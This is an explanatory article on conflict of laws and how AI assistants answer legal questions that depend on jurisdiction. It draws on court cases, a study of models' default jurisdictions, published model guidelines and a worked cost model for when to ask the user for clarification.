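# Conflict of laws and AI answers that depend on jurisdiction

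## Conflict of laws and the position of an AI assistant

Conflict of laws, called private international law in much of the world, is the set of rules a legal system uses to handle cases connected with more than one legal system. Examples include a contract between firms on two continents, a marriage in one country that ends in another and a car crash on holiday abroad. In each case, more than one body of law could apply, and the results may differ. Despite the word "international", most of these rules are national. France and Japan each have their own, as does each state in the United States, so even a dispute between neighbours on either side of a state line can require them.

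AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini face a similar difficulty. People in many countries ask the same assistant legal questions, often without naming a jurisdiction (a place or community with its own law), even though the right answer may depend on which one applies.

A tenant who has just moved out of a flat might ask an AI assistant how long the landlord has to return the deposit. The assistant might reply that the landlord has 21 days to return either the whole sum or part of it with an itemised list of deductions, and must attach invoices or receipts if the deductions come to more than $125. This is correct for California, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, but wrong for a flat in Brooklyn. The landlord there has 14 days, according to the New York City Rent Guidelines Board's *Security deposits* page, and in apartments outside rent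 regulation a landlord who misses the deadline loses the right to keep any of the money.

Suppose the tenant left such an apartment on 1 March and a list of deductions arrives on the 19th. The landlord could not deduct anything after the 15th, but a tenant relying on the Californian answer will think the list came three days early. The tenant would struggle to spot the error because much of the answer also holds in New York. Landlords in both states must itemise what they keep and cannot charge for ordinary wear and tear.

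The starting point of the deadline can differ as well as its length. In England and Wales, according to the British government's page on *Tenancy deposit protection*, a landlord has 10 days to return the deposit, counted from the day landlord and tenant agree how much is to be returned, not from the day the tenant leaves. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate schemes.

Assistants have made mistakes of this kind. In 2024, researchers at The Open University in Britain put six questions of the sort its free law clinic receives to four chatbots, all now long obsolete. The first answers were often based on American law, and often the user had no way to tell. The British consumer organisation Which? reports a newer case in *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. In September 2025, it put 40 questions to six tools from a UK internet connection. One question was whether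 the user needed travel insurance. ChatGPT replied that insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, the European countries that have dropped checks at their common borders. That rule applies only to people who travel on a visa, which UK residents do not need.

In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, Davies (2026), a defence lawyer in Kansas, gives the example of a client charged in Kansas who brings a promising Tennessee ruling from a chatbot. Before the ruling is of any use, Davies has to read it, check whether its rule is also good law in Kansas, and compare the facts of the two cases.

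### How many people ask

In the United States, 24% of adults have used AI to answer a legal question and another 40% would consider it, according to Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026). Clio, which sells software to law firms, also found that 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. In Britain, 39% of the 2,000 people surveyed by the comparison website Uswitch would consider putting a legal question to AI instead of a solicitor (Rose, *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor*, 2026).

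Reports of what people have done are firmer evidence than statements about what they would consider doing. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a study by the British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, which asked 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026 what they had done about real disputes. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of that group (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The British figure isn't comparable with Clio's 24%, which covers any legal question an adult has ever put to an AI, whether or not it involved a dispute.

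Only 6% of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE sample relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources, against 1.9 for everyone else. Checking other sources should expose some answers based on the wrong jurisdiction's law, though a second website will help only if it covers the right jurisdiction. A local solicitor would be a better check, but only 33.9% of the chatbot users had sought a solicitor's advice, against 44.6% of the others.

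### Court, law and judgment

A court that receives a case with a foreign element may have to decide whether it is competent to hear the case, which country's law to apply if it is, and whether any earlier ruling by a foreign court counts. The textbook *International Commercial Litigation* gives these three questions as the traditional English division of the subject, and adds the related problem of how a court finds out what foreign law provides. Lawyers usually call a court's power to hear a case its "jurisdiction", but that word also means a place with its own law, so "competence" is the safer term.

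A court may be the right one to hear a case and still have to decide it under another country's law, which tends to surprise people outside the legal profession.

For example, a woman who lives in Lyon is crossing a street in Lisbon when a car hits her. The driver lives in Munich, and she sues him there because courts in EU countries can generally hear cases against people who live in their country. Germany is therefore the forum, the legal system in which the case is heard, and German law is forum law. The court follows German procedure, but it needs a choice-of-law rule to determine which country's law governs what the driver owes. For accidents, that rule comes from a 2007 EU regulation that lawyers call Rome II. Its basic rule selects the law of the country where the injury happened. The place of injury is the connecting factor, the fact that ties the question to a legal system. Because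 the injury happened in Portugal, Portuguese law is the applicable law, and the Munich court will use it to decide whether the driver is liable and for how much.

If the injured woman also lives in Germany, a different rule in Rome II applies the law of the country where both people live. German law would then govern the compensation for a collision in Portugal, although the judge would still take account of Portuguese traffic rules in assessing how the man drove. A court outside the European Union would apply its own choice-of-law rules and might choose a different law.

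Recognition comes last, after a court has given judgment. If the driver keeps his savings in Switzerland, the woman will have to ask the Swiss authorities to enforce her German judgment without a second trial. Bonomi (2019), in *New challenges in the context of recognition and enforcement of judgments*, treats recognition as an essential part of conflict of laws, on the ground that the field exists to coordinate national legal systems. Without recognition, the woman's judgment would still be valid in Germany, but she could not use it to collect from the driver's Swiss savings.

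The deposit question also has a connecting factor, the location of the flat, but it is easy to pick the wrong one. If the tenant has moved from the flat in Brooklyn to Los Angeles and asks from the new address, an assistant that relies on the user's current location will give California's 21-day deadline, even though New York law applies. The answer will be wrong even if the assistant has the user's location right.

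Jurists have long disagreed about why a court should ever apply foreign law, and today's methods descend from their different answers. Joseph Story, a justice of the US Supreme Court, drew on seventeenth-century Dutch jurists in his *Commentaries on the Conflict of Laws* (1834) to argue that a sovereign state has no duty to obey foreign law but applies it out of comity, a courtesy based on mutual interest. The Prussian jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, writing in 1849, started from the legal relationship instead of the state. He held that every legal relationship has a "seat" in some territory, such as where a person lives or where a thing is located, and that if judges everywhere looked for the same seat, a case would end the same way in any court. In the twentieth century, American scholars, above all Brainerd Currie, objected that a rule like "place of injury" selects a law without regard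 to its content. They wanted courts to consider the policy behind each law and whether the state had a stake in the case. If both parties to the Lisbon accident live in Germany, a follower of Currie would ask what interest Portugal has in setting the damages that one owes the other.

### Private-law, regulatory and status questions

Courts developed these methods mainly for disputes between private parties. People ask AI assistants about much more than such disputes, and it helps to distinguish three kinds of question.

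Private-law questions concern what people owe one another, for example under a contract, after an accident or from an inheritance. The tenant's deposit is one such question, and so are most of the subjects that JUSTICE found in the conversations people shared, such as faulty goods, rent disputes and unfair dismissal. A court will normally choose one law for each issue in these cases.

Regulatory questions concern what a state allows, taxes or licenses, such as whether a nurse may practise, whether a drone needs registration or whether a traveller must carry insurance. Selecting one law fits these questions badly, because a public authority ordinarily enforces its own rules and leaves other states to enforce theirs. A Spanish tax inspector applies Spanish tax law without asking whether German law has a closer connection with the taxpayer. Someone who lives in one country and works in another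 may have to comply with the rules of both, so an accurate answer that covers only one country can still get the user fined.

Status questions concern what a person or an entity is in law, such as who is married, who is a child's parent, who is a citizen, or which territory is a recognised state. Two countries can give opposite answers about the same couple, and each will be correct under its own law. Marriage and parentage have long been part of conflict of laws, but citizenship and the recognition of states belong to public law and international law, so the technique courts use in conflict of laws offers at most analogies for them.

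A single question from a user can raise issues of status, private law and regulation. For example, a man may ask who inherits his late husband's flat in a country that does not recognise marriages between men. Whether that country will treat him as a surviving spouse is a matter of status. Who inherits is a matter of private law, and the connecting factor may be the dead man's last home or the location of the flat, depending on the country. The tax due is a regulatory matter, and two countries may both claim some. An assistant that treats all this as one question about inheritance could correctly describe a spouse's share to a man whom the country where the flat is located does not regard as a spouse.

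### From the court to the assistant

A court has the advantage of knowing where it is. Its own law supplies the choice-of-law rules, and the parties' papers supply names, addresses and dates. An assistant belongs to no forum, decides nothing and may have only a single line of text to go on. Max Beckett of Uswitch, whom Rose quotes, says that a chatbot can respond only to the information it has, while a solicitor is trained to ask for the details that could change the position. An assistant can ask for details too, but it has to know which ones to ask for, and centuries of practice in conflict of laws can help with that.

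Judges and scholars worked the technique out for courts, so its extension to assistants is an inference, and at some steps a weak one. It suggests roughly this order of work:

1. Notice that the answer depends on a jurisdiction and check whether the user has named one. If not, ask, or assume one openly.
2. Classify the question, because the classification determines which fact matters.
3. Use that fact to find the applicable law. Some legal systems do this by fixed rules, others by flexible standards or by comparing the policies behind the laws.
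4. Work out which court or agency would decide the matter, since it will follow its own choice-of-law rules.
5. If the question is regulatory, look for every law that applies instead of stopping at one.
6. Find out whether the user or a contract has chosen a law, and whether the choice holds.
7. If a status is at issue, check it in each country where the user needs it.
8. Allow for legal pluralism, the coexistence of several legal orders, some of them religious or customary, over the same people.
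9. State what the law in question provides, and include a scope statement, a sentence that tells the user whose law the answer describes.

The steps need not be taken strictly in this order, because a judge knows the forum from the start, while an assistant may learn late in a conversation, or never, where a dispute will be heard. Most questions need only a few of the steps. For the tenant, the assistant only has to establish that the flat is in New York City, wherever the tenant is now, and give the 14 days as New York's rule.

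Even when an AI answer identifies the right law, it can describe a version that is not in force. *Using AI for help with workplace questions*, a guidance page from Australia's workplace regulator, the Fair Work Ombudsman, warns that AI answers can mix countries and time periods. In its example, a Google AI summary leads an employee named Sam to believe that his pay is too low under his award, which sets minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation. The summary has the right country and award, but it describes changes that have not yet come into force.

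## When a question names no jurisdiction

English courts sometimes decide a case under English law even though their own choice-of-law rules point to another country's law. In *Romalpa* (1976), a leading case on whether a seller can keep ownership of goods until the buyer pays, the contract terms were in Dutch and said Dutch law governed. The court had a good reason to apply English law, because neither side relied on Dutch law. AI assistants also tend to apply one country's law when a question doesn't name a jurisdiction, but it's doubtful that they have the same reason.

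### What courts do when nobody raises foreign law

The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *FS Cairo (Nile Plaza) LLC v Lady Brownlie* (2021). In January 2010 Lady Brownlie and her husband were on holiday in Cairo when their car crashed during a tour she had booked through their hotel. He died and she was seriously injured. She sued the hotel's operator, an Egyptian company, in England. Both sides agreed that Egyptian law governed her claims, since the accident happened in Egypt and the company had its central administration there.

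Lady Brownlie had to show that her claim had a real prospect of success before she could serve it on a company abroad. The company objected that her evidence of Egyptian law supported only part of her case. In reply, she cited a rule from the standard English textbook, Dicey, Morris and Collins, that the court will apply English law if it has no satisfactory evidence of foreign law.

Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court on this issue, thought that lawyers had long confused two different rules under that formula.

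He called one of them the default rule. If neither party pleads foreign law, that is, raises it in their formal statement of case, the court applies English law in its own right. In English civil procedure the parties define the issues, and a judge has no general duty to apply a rule that neither of them relies on. They may well be content with English law, because proving foreign law costs money and often wouldn't change the result. But once a party pleads foreign law, and is right that it applies, the default rule no longer applies. A claimant who then fails to prove a good claim under the foreign law loses. Lady Brownlie had claimed damages under Egyptian law, so she couldn't rely on the default rule.

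The other rule, the presumption of similarity, concerns what the foreign law provides. The court still applies Egyptian law, but until someone produces better evidence it may presume that Egyptian law is materially similar to English law, meaning that any differences are unlikely to change the outcome. Lord Leggatt allowed this only where similarity is "a fair and reasonable assumption to make in the particular case". Lady Brownlie's claims passed that test because it seemed reasonable to presume that any legal system would make a hotel answerable in some way for the safety of guests it takes on a chauffeured excursion. The presumption was enough at an early stage of the case, but relying on it at trial would be much riskier, and the court upheld an order that she set out the Egyptian rules behind her claims.

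In several of the older cases that Lord Leggatt reviewed, courts refused to apply the presumption. In 1909 an English judge would not presume that Monte Carlo had the same gaming law as England, because it was well known that roulette was lawful there. In 2001 an Australian court would not presume that Germany taxed capital gains as Australia did. In 2002 the English Court of Appeal would not presume that Pennsylvania had the same limits on company distributions as England, because the English limits came from a European directive.

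Lord Leggatt drew some rough guidance from cases like these. The presumption is safer between two common-law countries than between England and a country whose law descends from Roman law, and safer for a broad principle than for a statute that sets up a local scheme of regulation. It can also be safer for one part of a rule than for another. A court might reasonably presume that a foreign law lets a widow claim damages for bereavement, but it would be harder to presume that an unmarried partner can claim them too, as English law now allows.

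Teo (2025), in *The Inference of Similarity*, argues that even the word "presumption" is too strong. A true presumption lets a court proceed as if something were so while the evidence remains uncertain, whereas an inference requires the court to believe it on the evidence. Teo thinks a court should find similarity only when it can reliably infer that the foreign court would rule the same way, for instance because the two legal systems share a tradition.

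In many legal systems, judges must apply choice-of-law rules whether or not the parties raise them. In the earlier example of the Lisbon accident, the German judge must find out what Portuguese law provides even if neither party mentions Portugal. An English court would normally apply English law in that situation. French courts must raise foreign law themselves where the parties can't freely give up the rights at stake, as with parentage, but can generally leave it to the parties in an ordinary claim for money.

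The default rule looks like a poor model for an assistant. It treats silence as a choice, which is fair when both sides could have raised foreign law and usually had lawyers to tell them so. But a tenant who asks about a deposit without mentioning New York hasn't chosen Californian law, and may not know that the deadline varies. An assistant also has no forum law to fall back on. Its position is closer to the German judge's, because the user depends on it to notice that another law may apply.

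The presumption of similarity transfers much better. Before answering a question without a location, an assistant needs to know whether the answer would change depending on which of the possible laws applies to the user. Lord Leggatt's guidance is a reasonable starting point for judging this. Without knowing the state, an assistant can fairly safely tell an American tenant that the landlord can't charge for ordinary wear and tear, but it can't safely say how many days the landlord has to return the deposit.

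### What assistants assume

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured which country's law a model uses by default. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as tax, employment, pensions and data protection, none of which named a country, statute or agency. A typical prompt reads "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They gave each prompt to seven models in English and in Chinese: four American models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

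They repeated the whole set under three system prompt conditions. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. One condition added no instruction, another told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and the third told it to give only its single best answer. This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model had written each answer, labelled each by the country whose framework it mainly used.

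The table gives averages over all seven models, calculated from the rates that Wang and Suresh report for the American and Chinese groups and rounded to whole percentages.

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Another single jurisdiction | Several compared | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| None added | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
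| Helpful | English | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
| One answer only | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of their English answers used a US framework and 53.3% of their Chinese answers used a Chinese one. Without that requirement, roughly seven in ten English answers either compared several countries or stayed with general principles. So in English, the American default mostly appears only when a model has to give a single answer.

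When asked in Chinese, the models often used a Chinese framework even before they were pressed to give one answer, and pressing them barely changed the overall rate, from 51% to 53%. But the American models used a Chinese framework more often under pressure (58.8% of answers in Chinese, up from 42.9%), while the Chinese models used one less often (46.1%, down from 61.7%) and gave generic answers instead.

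Under all three system prompts, all seven models were more likely to use a US framework in English and a Chinese framework in Chinese. The results don't support the idea that each model favours its maker's country. When asked in English for a single answer, the Chinese models used US law more often than the American models, 81.1% of the time against 69.6%.

Wang and Suresh can't say what causes the pattern. They suggest that English web text, which makes up most of the training data of a model like Llama 3, comes disproportionately from American contexts, so "income tax" tends to appear near American agencies and statutes. Feedback from American annotators during later training may add to the effect. Developers may also add hidden instructions about location.

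The labelling looks reliable enough for the main finding. A second coder relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them. But the labels count both an answer that opens with "In the United States" and one that describes American rules as if they held everywhere as US answers, though the difference matters a great deal to a user. There is also no separate label for answers that ask which country the user means. The study therefore measures which law the models used, but not how often they misled users about where that law applies.

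The prompts also give less context than real questions. Few people type a noun phrase like "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They write that their boss in Leeds hasn't paid them, which gives the model a clue to the jurisdiction. Real conversations also allow follow-up questions, which the study didn't test. It covers only two languages and did not observe users, so it can't show how many people would notice a wrong framework or lose anything by following it. Two of the models have only eight billion parameters, and by July 2026 OpenAI had a newer flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

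The prompts also contain clues to jurisdiction besides their language, which complicates how to read the result. The English ones use American spelling ("labor unions", where a British user would write "trade unions"). The Chinese ones are in simplified characters, standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and the prompt on administrative appeals uses *xingzheng fuyi*, a procedure named in mainland Chinese legislation. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that the two sets differ in wording as well as language, and that they measure the contrast a user would meet, not the effect of language alone. Some of what looks like a response to language may be a response to these other clues, and it isn't unreasonable for a model to use them.

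### Language, location and other clues

The language of a question is evidence of its jurisdiction. Someone who writes in Icelandic is probably asking about Iceland, but English is weak evidence because dozens of countries use it in their law. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report in the magazine *CanadianSME* that accountants have had to correct AI tax guidance that applied American rules to Canadians.

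A migrant's jurisdiction is hard to infer from language. Migrants often write in the language they find most comfortable, but their taxes, jobs and housing fall under the law of the country they have moved to. A Chinese student in Ohio who asks in Chinese how to file a tax return needs American rules, though the language suggests Chinese ones. Wang and Suresh conclude that designers should treat input language as only a weak signal of jurisdiction.

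Vocabulary is usually a better clue. A user who mentions HMRC, the British tax authority, has effectively named the country. A sum in pounds or the word "solicitor" also narrows the possibilities, but not as much.

An internet connection can reveal roughly where a user is, which is what an assistant needs when people ask whether they may drink alcohol in the park they're standing in. It is much less useful when the question is about a deposit on a flat in a city the user has left, or when a traveller asks about a job at home. The location may also be too broad. Knowing that a tenant is in the United States doesn't settle a question on which California and New York differ. Wang and Suresh's labels don't show when an answer applies the wrong state's law, since Californian and New York answers both count as American.

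Details stored from earlier conversations can indicate the jurisdiction if the user hasn't moved. When clues conflict, as when a question in Chinese comes from a connection in Ohio, the conflict is a reason not to rely on either clue alone.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose a user asks, "Can my employer dismiss me without notice?" In most US states the answer is generally yes. In Britain an employer must usually give at least a week's notice to anyone it has employed for a month or more, unless it dismisses them for gross misconduct. If the context doesn't show where the user works, an assistant can do four things.

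The AI can assume a jurisdiction without saying so and reply that the employer can. This reply is the quickest to read, but its assumption is the hardest for a British employee to notice, because nothing in it suggests that another country might have a different rule.

An AI system can give the same answer with a scope statement, such as "In most US states, yes," so that a British reader can notice that it may not apply to them. Wang and Suresh recommend putting the scope first, which makes sense because a reader who sees "yes" may stop there. The scope also has to be narrow enough. "Under US law" would not help with the tenant's deposit, because deposit rules vary by state.

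An AI can compare the laws of several jurisdictions. This helps a user who doesn't want to say where they live, or who is deciding between two countries. It also makes the answer longer, and a reader whose country isn't included learns only that the rules vary.

The assistant can instead ask where the user works. If the user replies correctly, the assistant can give one short answer under the right law. But asking delays the answer and requires some effort from a user who may have expected to be finished already.

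Developers' published guidelines address the choice between asking and assuming in general terms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. The assistant should first look for the missing information in the context or in trusted sources, and ask the user only if uncertainty remains. It should usually attempt an answer and mention what would improve it, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

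Two examples in that guidance show when OpenAI wants the assistant to assume a meaning and when it wants the assistant to ask. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, say so, and invite a correction. Asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota counts as a violation. In the other example, a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants. This could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, an American football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. The assistant should ask which one or give a comprehensive answer, unless it already knows that the user supports one of them. Guessing San Francisco without any context counts as a violation.

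The difference seems to be that one Rochester is a much more likely guess than the other, while no Giants team stands out as much. By that reasoning, a question in English about dismissal that names no jurisdiction is more like the Giants example, and more is at stake than in either. This is an inference, because the examples in this part of the guidance aren't about law.

In a third example, an assistant can't easily ask a clarifying question because a developer wants code translated into JavaScript with only valid code in the output. The approved response opens with a comment naming the environment the code is meant for. A form letter or a table can include a scope statement in much the same way.

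OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty supports stating which jurisdiction an answer covers. The *Model Spec* ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An answer that applies the wrong country's law without saying so is a confident wrong answer, even if it describes that law accurately. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so the guidance describes an aim. The release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions list changes on matters such as teenagers and false premises but don't mention this guidance.

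### When asking is worth the trouble

Advice to "weigh the costs" doesn't settle much until someone quantifies them. The following model uses invented figures to illustrate which quantities matter.

If the assistant answers without saying which jurisdiction it has assumed, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*. Here *p* is the chance that the assumed jurisdiction is right, *d* is the chance that, if it is wrong, the correct law differs enough to change what the user should do, and *L* is the loss from following the wrong law.

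Suppose a scope statement adds a burden of 0.5 in extra reading and removes 80% of the expected loss, because most people who see the wrong country's name will look elsewhere, while a clarifying question adds a burden of 2 and removes the loss entirely. The response with the lowest total of added burden and remaining expected loss in each row is in bold.

| Question | *p* | *d* | *L* | Answer silently | State the scope | Ask |
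|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to challenge my dismissal? | 0.75 | 0.6 | 100 | 15 | 3.5 | **2** |
| Can I return a faulty kettle? | 0.9 | 0.3 | 40 | 1.2 | **0.74** | 2 |
| Must my friend repay the money I lent him? | 0.75 | 0.05 | 20 | **0.25** | 0.55 | 2 |

In the dismissal case, an answer that names no jurisdiction has a one in four chance of assuming the wrong place, and the rule in the right place will probably be different. The expected loss is 0.25 × 0.6 × 100, or 15. A scope statement reduces this to 3 but adds 0.5 of its own, for a total of 3.5. An answer to the loan question is just as likely to assume the wrong place, but it needs no precaution because nearly every legal system makes people repay what they borrowed. Lord Leggatt would allow the presumption of similarity in such a case.

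With these values, the best response depends only on the expected loss from answering without stating the scope. If that loss is below 0.625, the assistant should just answer. Between 0.625 and 7.5 it should state the scope, and above 7.5 it should ask for the jurisdiction. Stating the scope is best over a wide range, which fits OpenAI's preference for stating an assumption over asking trivial questions. It also fits Wang and Suresh's advice that systems ask or give a concise scope warning whenever the jurisdiction is missing and the question clearly depends on it.

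The 80% figure is the weakest. If naming the jurisdiction removed only half of the loss, asking would become the better choice once the expected loss passed 3, instead of 7.5. If it removed 95%, a scope statement would be best up to an expected loss of 30, and the dismissal question wouldn't justify a clarifying question. Wang and Suresh call for user studies that measure the accuracy, usability and burden of clarifying questions, scope labels and short comparisons. Such studies could replace the guess of 80% with a measured figure.

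The model also overstates the benefit of asking because it assumes that the reply always solves the problem. Users may give the wrong fact, like a tenant who names the city they now live in when the assistant needed to know where the flat is. If a question removes only 90% of the loss, the total loss from asking in the dismissal case rises from 2 to 3.5, the same as for the scope statement. The case for asking therefore depends heavily on asking for the right fact.

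Wang and Suresh warn that frequent clarifying questions may burden newcomers, international students and others who don't yet know the local terms the most. "Which jurisdiction governs your employment?" is a hard question for someone who doesn't know the word "jurisdiction". If the burden of answering is 4 for that person instead of 2, the scope statement is the better choice in the dismissal case too. But much of this burden depends on the wording. Most people can say which town they work in, and the assistant can work out the jurisdiction from that.

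One clarifying question can also serve several answers. If a user asks three questions like the one about the kettle, the total burden is 2.22 when each answer carries a scope statement, and 2 when the assistant settles the country for all three with a single question at the start. A court likewise saves effort by establishing the facts of a case once, but an assistant has to check that the same fact still matters when the conversation moves from a kettle to an inheritance.

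A comparison becomes more attractive when the AI can't ask, as in an email reply that nobody will follow up. Suppose that reading the comparison adds a loss of 1.5, that it covers the right law for 95% of users, and that a scope statement protects the remaining 5% as well as it did before. In the dismissal case, the expected loss is then 2.1, nearly as good as asking and clearly better than the 3.5 for giving one law with its scope.

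The expected loss of 1.2 in the kettle example is an average over users. Nine in ten lose nothing from a silent answer, and the tenth loses 12. If the assistant always assumes American law for questions in English, the loss falls on the same people every time. A New Zealander, for example, has no chance of getting the right jurisdiction, even though the average user has a 90% chance. Wang and Suresh make the related point that multilingual users who know little about local institutions are the most exposed to a wrong default and the least able to recognise one. An assistant that has any evidence about where a particular user's affairs lie should estimate *p* from that evidence, not from the share of all its users who are American.

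## Classifying the question to find which fact matters

An assistant has to know what kind of question a user has before it can ask for the right fact. Each choice-of-law rule links a category of question to a connecting factor. For example, the law of the place where land lies governs its ownership, and the law of the place where a wedding is held governs its formalities. A court therefore has to classify (or "characterise") the question before it can look for the connecting factor.

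The category is usually obvious, but when it isn't, the choice of category can decide the case, as it did in *Raiffeisen Zentralbank v Five Star* (English Court of Appeal, 2001). An Austrian bank had lent money for a ship and taken over the owners' rights under the ship's insurance policy as security. The insurer was French, but the policy was governed by English law. After the ship sank another vessel in the Strait of Malacca, the bank and the Taiwanese owners of the lost vessel both claimed the insurance money. If their dispute was about a contract, English law applied and the bank would win. If it was about property, French law applied, because a debt counts as located where the debtor is. The Taiwanese owners would then win, because they had obtained attachment orders in France.

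The court classified the dispute as contractual. Lord Justice Mance, who gave the only judgment, pointed out that people invented these categories to help find the most appropriate law, so judges shouldn't apply them mechanically.

### Whose categories?

Legal systems divide the law in different ways. A rule that one country treats as part of inheritance law may belong to marital property law in another, so a court has to decide whose categories to use. It can't just use the categories of the law that applies, because it has to classify the question before it knows which law that is.

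Most courts start from forum law, since their own choice-of-law rules use its categories. Critics object that the result then depends on where the claimant sues. In *Huber v Steiner* (1835), an English court heard a claim on a promissory note governed by French law, which barred such claims after five years. The court classified the time limit as procedure, and English courts follow their own procedure, so the creditor could sue in England even though the French time limit had passed. Under an Act of 1984, English courts now generally apply the time limit of the law that governs the claim, but the choice of court can still change the result wherever two courts classify a rule differently.

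Another answer is to classify a foreign rule as its own legal system does. In *Re Maldonado* (1954), a person domiciled in Spain had died without a will or any heirs, leaving property in England. Under Spanish law the Spanish state was the last heir. That rule applied in England if it was a rule of inheritance, but if it was a rule about ownerless property, English law governed because the property was in England. The English court accepted that Spain was inheriting. But this approach is still circular, because the court needs a reason to consult Spanish categories before it knows that Spanish law applies. It also gives the court no way to choose between two foreign laws that might apply and that classify the matter differently. And it lets a state improve its claim to property abroad by calling itself an heir.

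The third answer is to use autonomous concepts, which belong to no single national system. Courts in the European Union do this when they apply EU choice-of-law rules, so that a word like "succession" means the same in Berlin and Stockholm. It works there because one court can settle the meaning for everyone, but France and Japan share no such court. An autonomous concept can also separate rules that a national legislature designed to work together, which is the main worry about the leading case.

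### A widow's extra quarter

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mahnkopf* judgment (2018) concerned a man who died in Berlin in August 2015, leaving a wife, one son and no will. Both spouses were German, had no marriage contract and had always been subject to the standard German property regime for spouses. He owned assets in Germany and half of a property in Sweden.

Under that regime each spouse keeps their own property, but when the marriage ends they equalise the gains each made during it. If it ends by death, German law adds a quarter of the estate to the survivor's share instead of calculating the gains, even if neither spouse gained anything. A spouse who inherits alongside children already gets a quarter, so Mrs Mahnkopf was entitled to half and her son to the other half.

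Nobody disputed these shares. She applied for a European Certificate of Succession, which proves an heir's rights across participating EU countries, to register the new owners in Sweden. The Berlin probate court refused to issue one because it considered the second quarter marital property, and the EU Succession Regulation, which creates the certificate, excludes marital property.

German lawyers had argued for decades about how to classify this quarter share. According to *The CJEU settles the issue of characterising the surviving spouse's share* (von Hein, 2018), some treated it as inheritance and others as marital property, while a minority would have allowed it only if both the law governing the inheritance and the law governing the marital property accepted it. In 2015 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had classified it as marital property under the older German choice-of-law rules,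 because its purpose is to wind up the spouses' finances and inheritance law is only the means.

The Court of Justice classified the rule as inheritance law because it applies to assets already in the estate and settles how much of them goes to the spouse rather than the other heirs. The judges also reasoned that a certificate that left out half of the widow's share would be of little use for proving her rights in Sweden.

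The choice matters because the two categories have different connecting factors. Unless the couple or the deceased has chosen a law, inheritance follows the law of the deceased's last habitual residence, while marital property generally follows the law of the couple's first shared habitual residence after the wedding. Von Hein warns that a move late in life can therefore defeat the surviving spouse's reasonable expectations.

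Suppose a couple live in Berlin from their wedding until they retire to another country, where the husband dies with €400,000 in his own name. The new country's inheritance law gives a widow only a tenth, because couples there normally own everything jointly and she would already have her half. She gets €40,000. If the extra quarter that German law gives a surviving spouse counted as marital property, she would have kept her right to it after the move and received another €100,000.

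The mismatch can also favour the widow. If a couple first lived in France under joint ownership and then moved to Berlin, she takes €200,000 of the €400,000 as her own half. German inheritance law gives her a quarter of the remaining €200,000, or €50,000, and the extra quarter would add €50,000 as compensation for gains she has already shared. Vilkelytė, in the *EU FamPro case book*, argues that courts should withhold the extra quarter here, and should adapt the rules to make up the difference where the two laws leave a spouse with too little. That seems sensible, but it means classification alone doesn't tell a widow what she will receive.

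Unlike a court, an assistant has no forum law to resolve the circularity, but it can often avoid the problem by trying each plausible classification and checking whether the applicable law changes. If Mrs Mahnkopf had asked an assistant how much of her husband's estate was hers, both classifications would have led to German law and the answer would have been half. For the couple who retired abroad, the classification changes the answer, and the assistant should tell the widow so. This lesson for assistants is an inference from the case.

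### Different laws for different issues

A court can split a case into issues and decide which law governs each, a practice called *dépeçage*. Marriage is a common example. Bornheim explains in *Same-Sex Marriages in Canadian Private International Law* that, in Canada's common-law provinces, the law of the place of the ceremony traditionally decides whether the couple followed the right procedure, while the law of each person's domicile (roughly, where they live and intend to stay) decides whether they were free to marry. Many American states have instead used the law of the place of the ceremony for both issues.

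Even a single claim for money can be split between two countries' laws. The Supreme Court of Israel's *Skornik v. Skornik* (1954) concerned a couple who had married in a civil ceremony in Poland and emigrated to Israel two years later. One of the judges applied Polish law to the wife's right to maintenance and Israeli law to the amount. The split has some logic, since the right came from a Polish marriage but she had to pay Israeli prices.

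Splitting a case lets a court apply the most suitable law to each issue, but those laws may not fit together, as in the example of the widow with €40,000. Dividing a case more finely increases the risk of a result that neither country's legislature would have wanted.

### When one answer depends on another

Sometimes a court can't answer the main question until it has answered another legal question, called the incidental question, which has its own choice-of-law rule. For instance, a woman's right to inherit as a widow depends on whether she was validly married. The court can apply its own choice-of-law rule for marriages, which keeps its view of the marriage the same in every case. Or it can leave the question to the legal system that governs the inheritance, which keeps its answer about the inheritance consistent with that system's.

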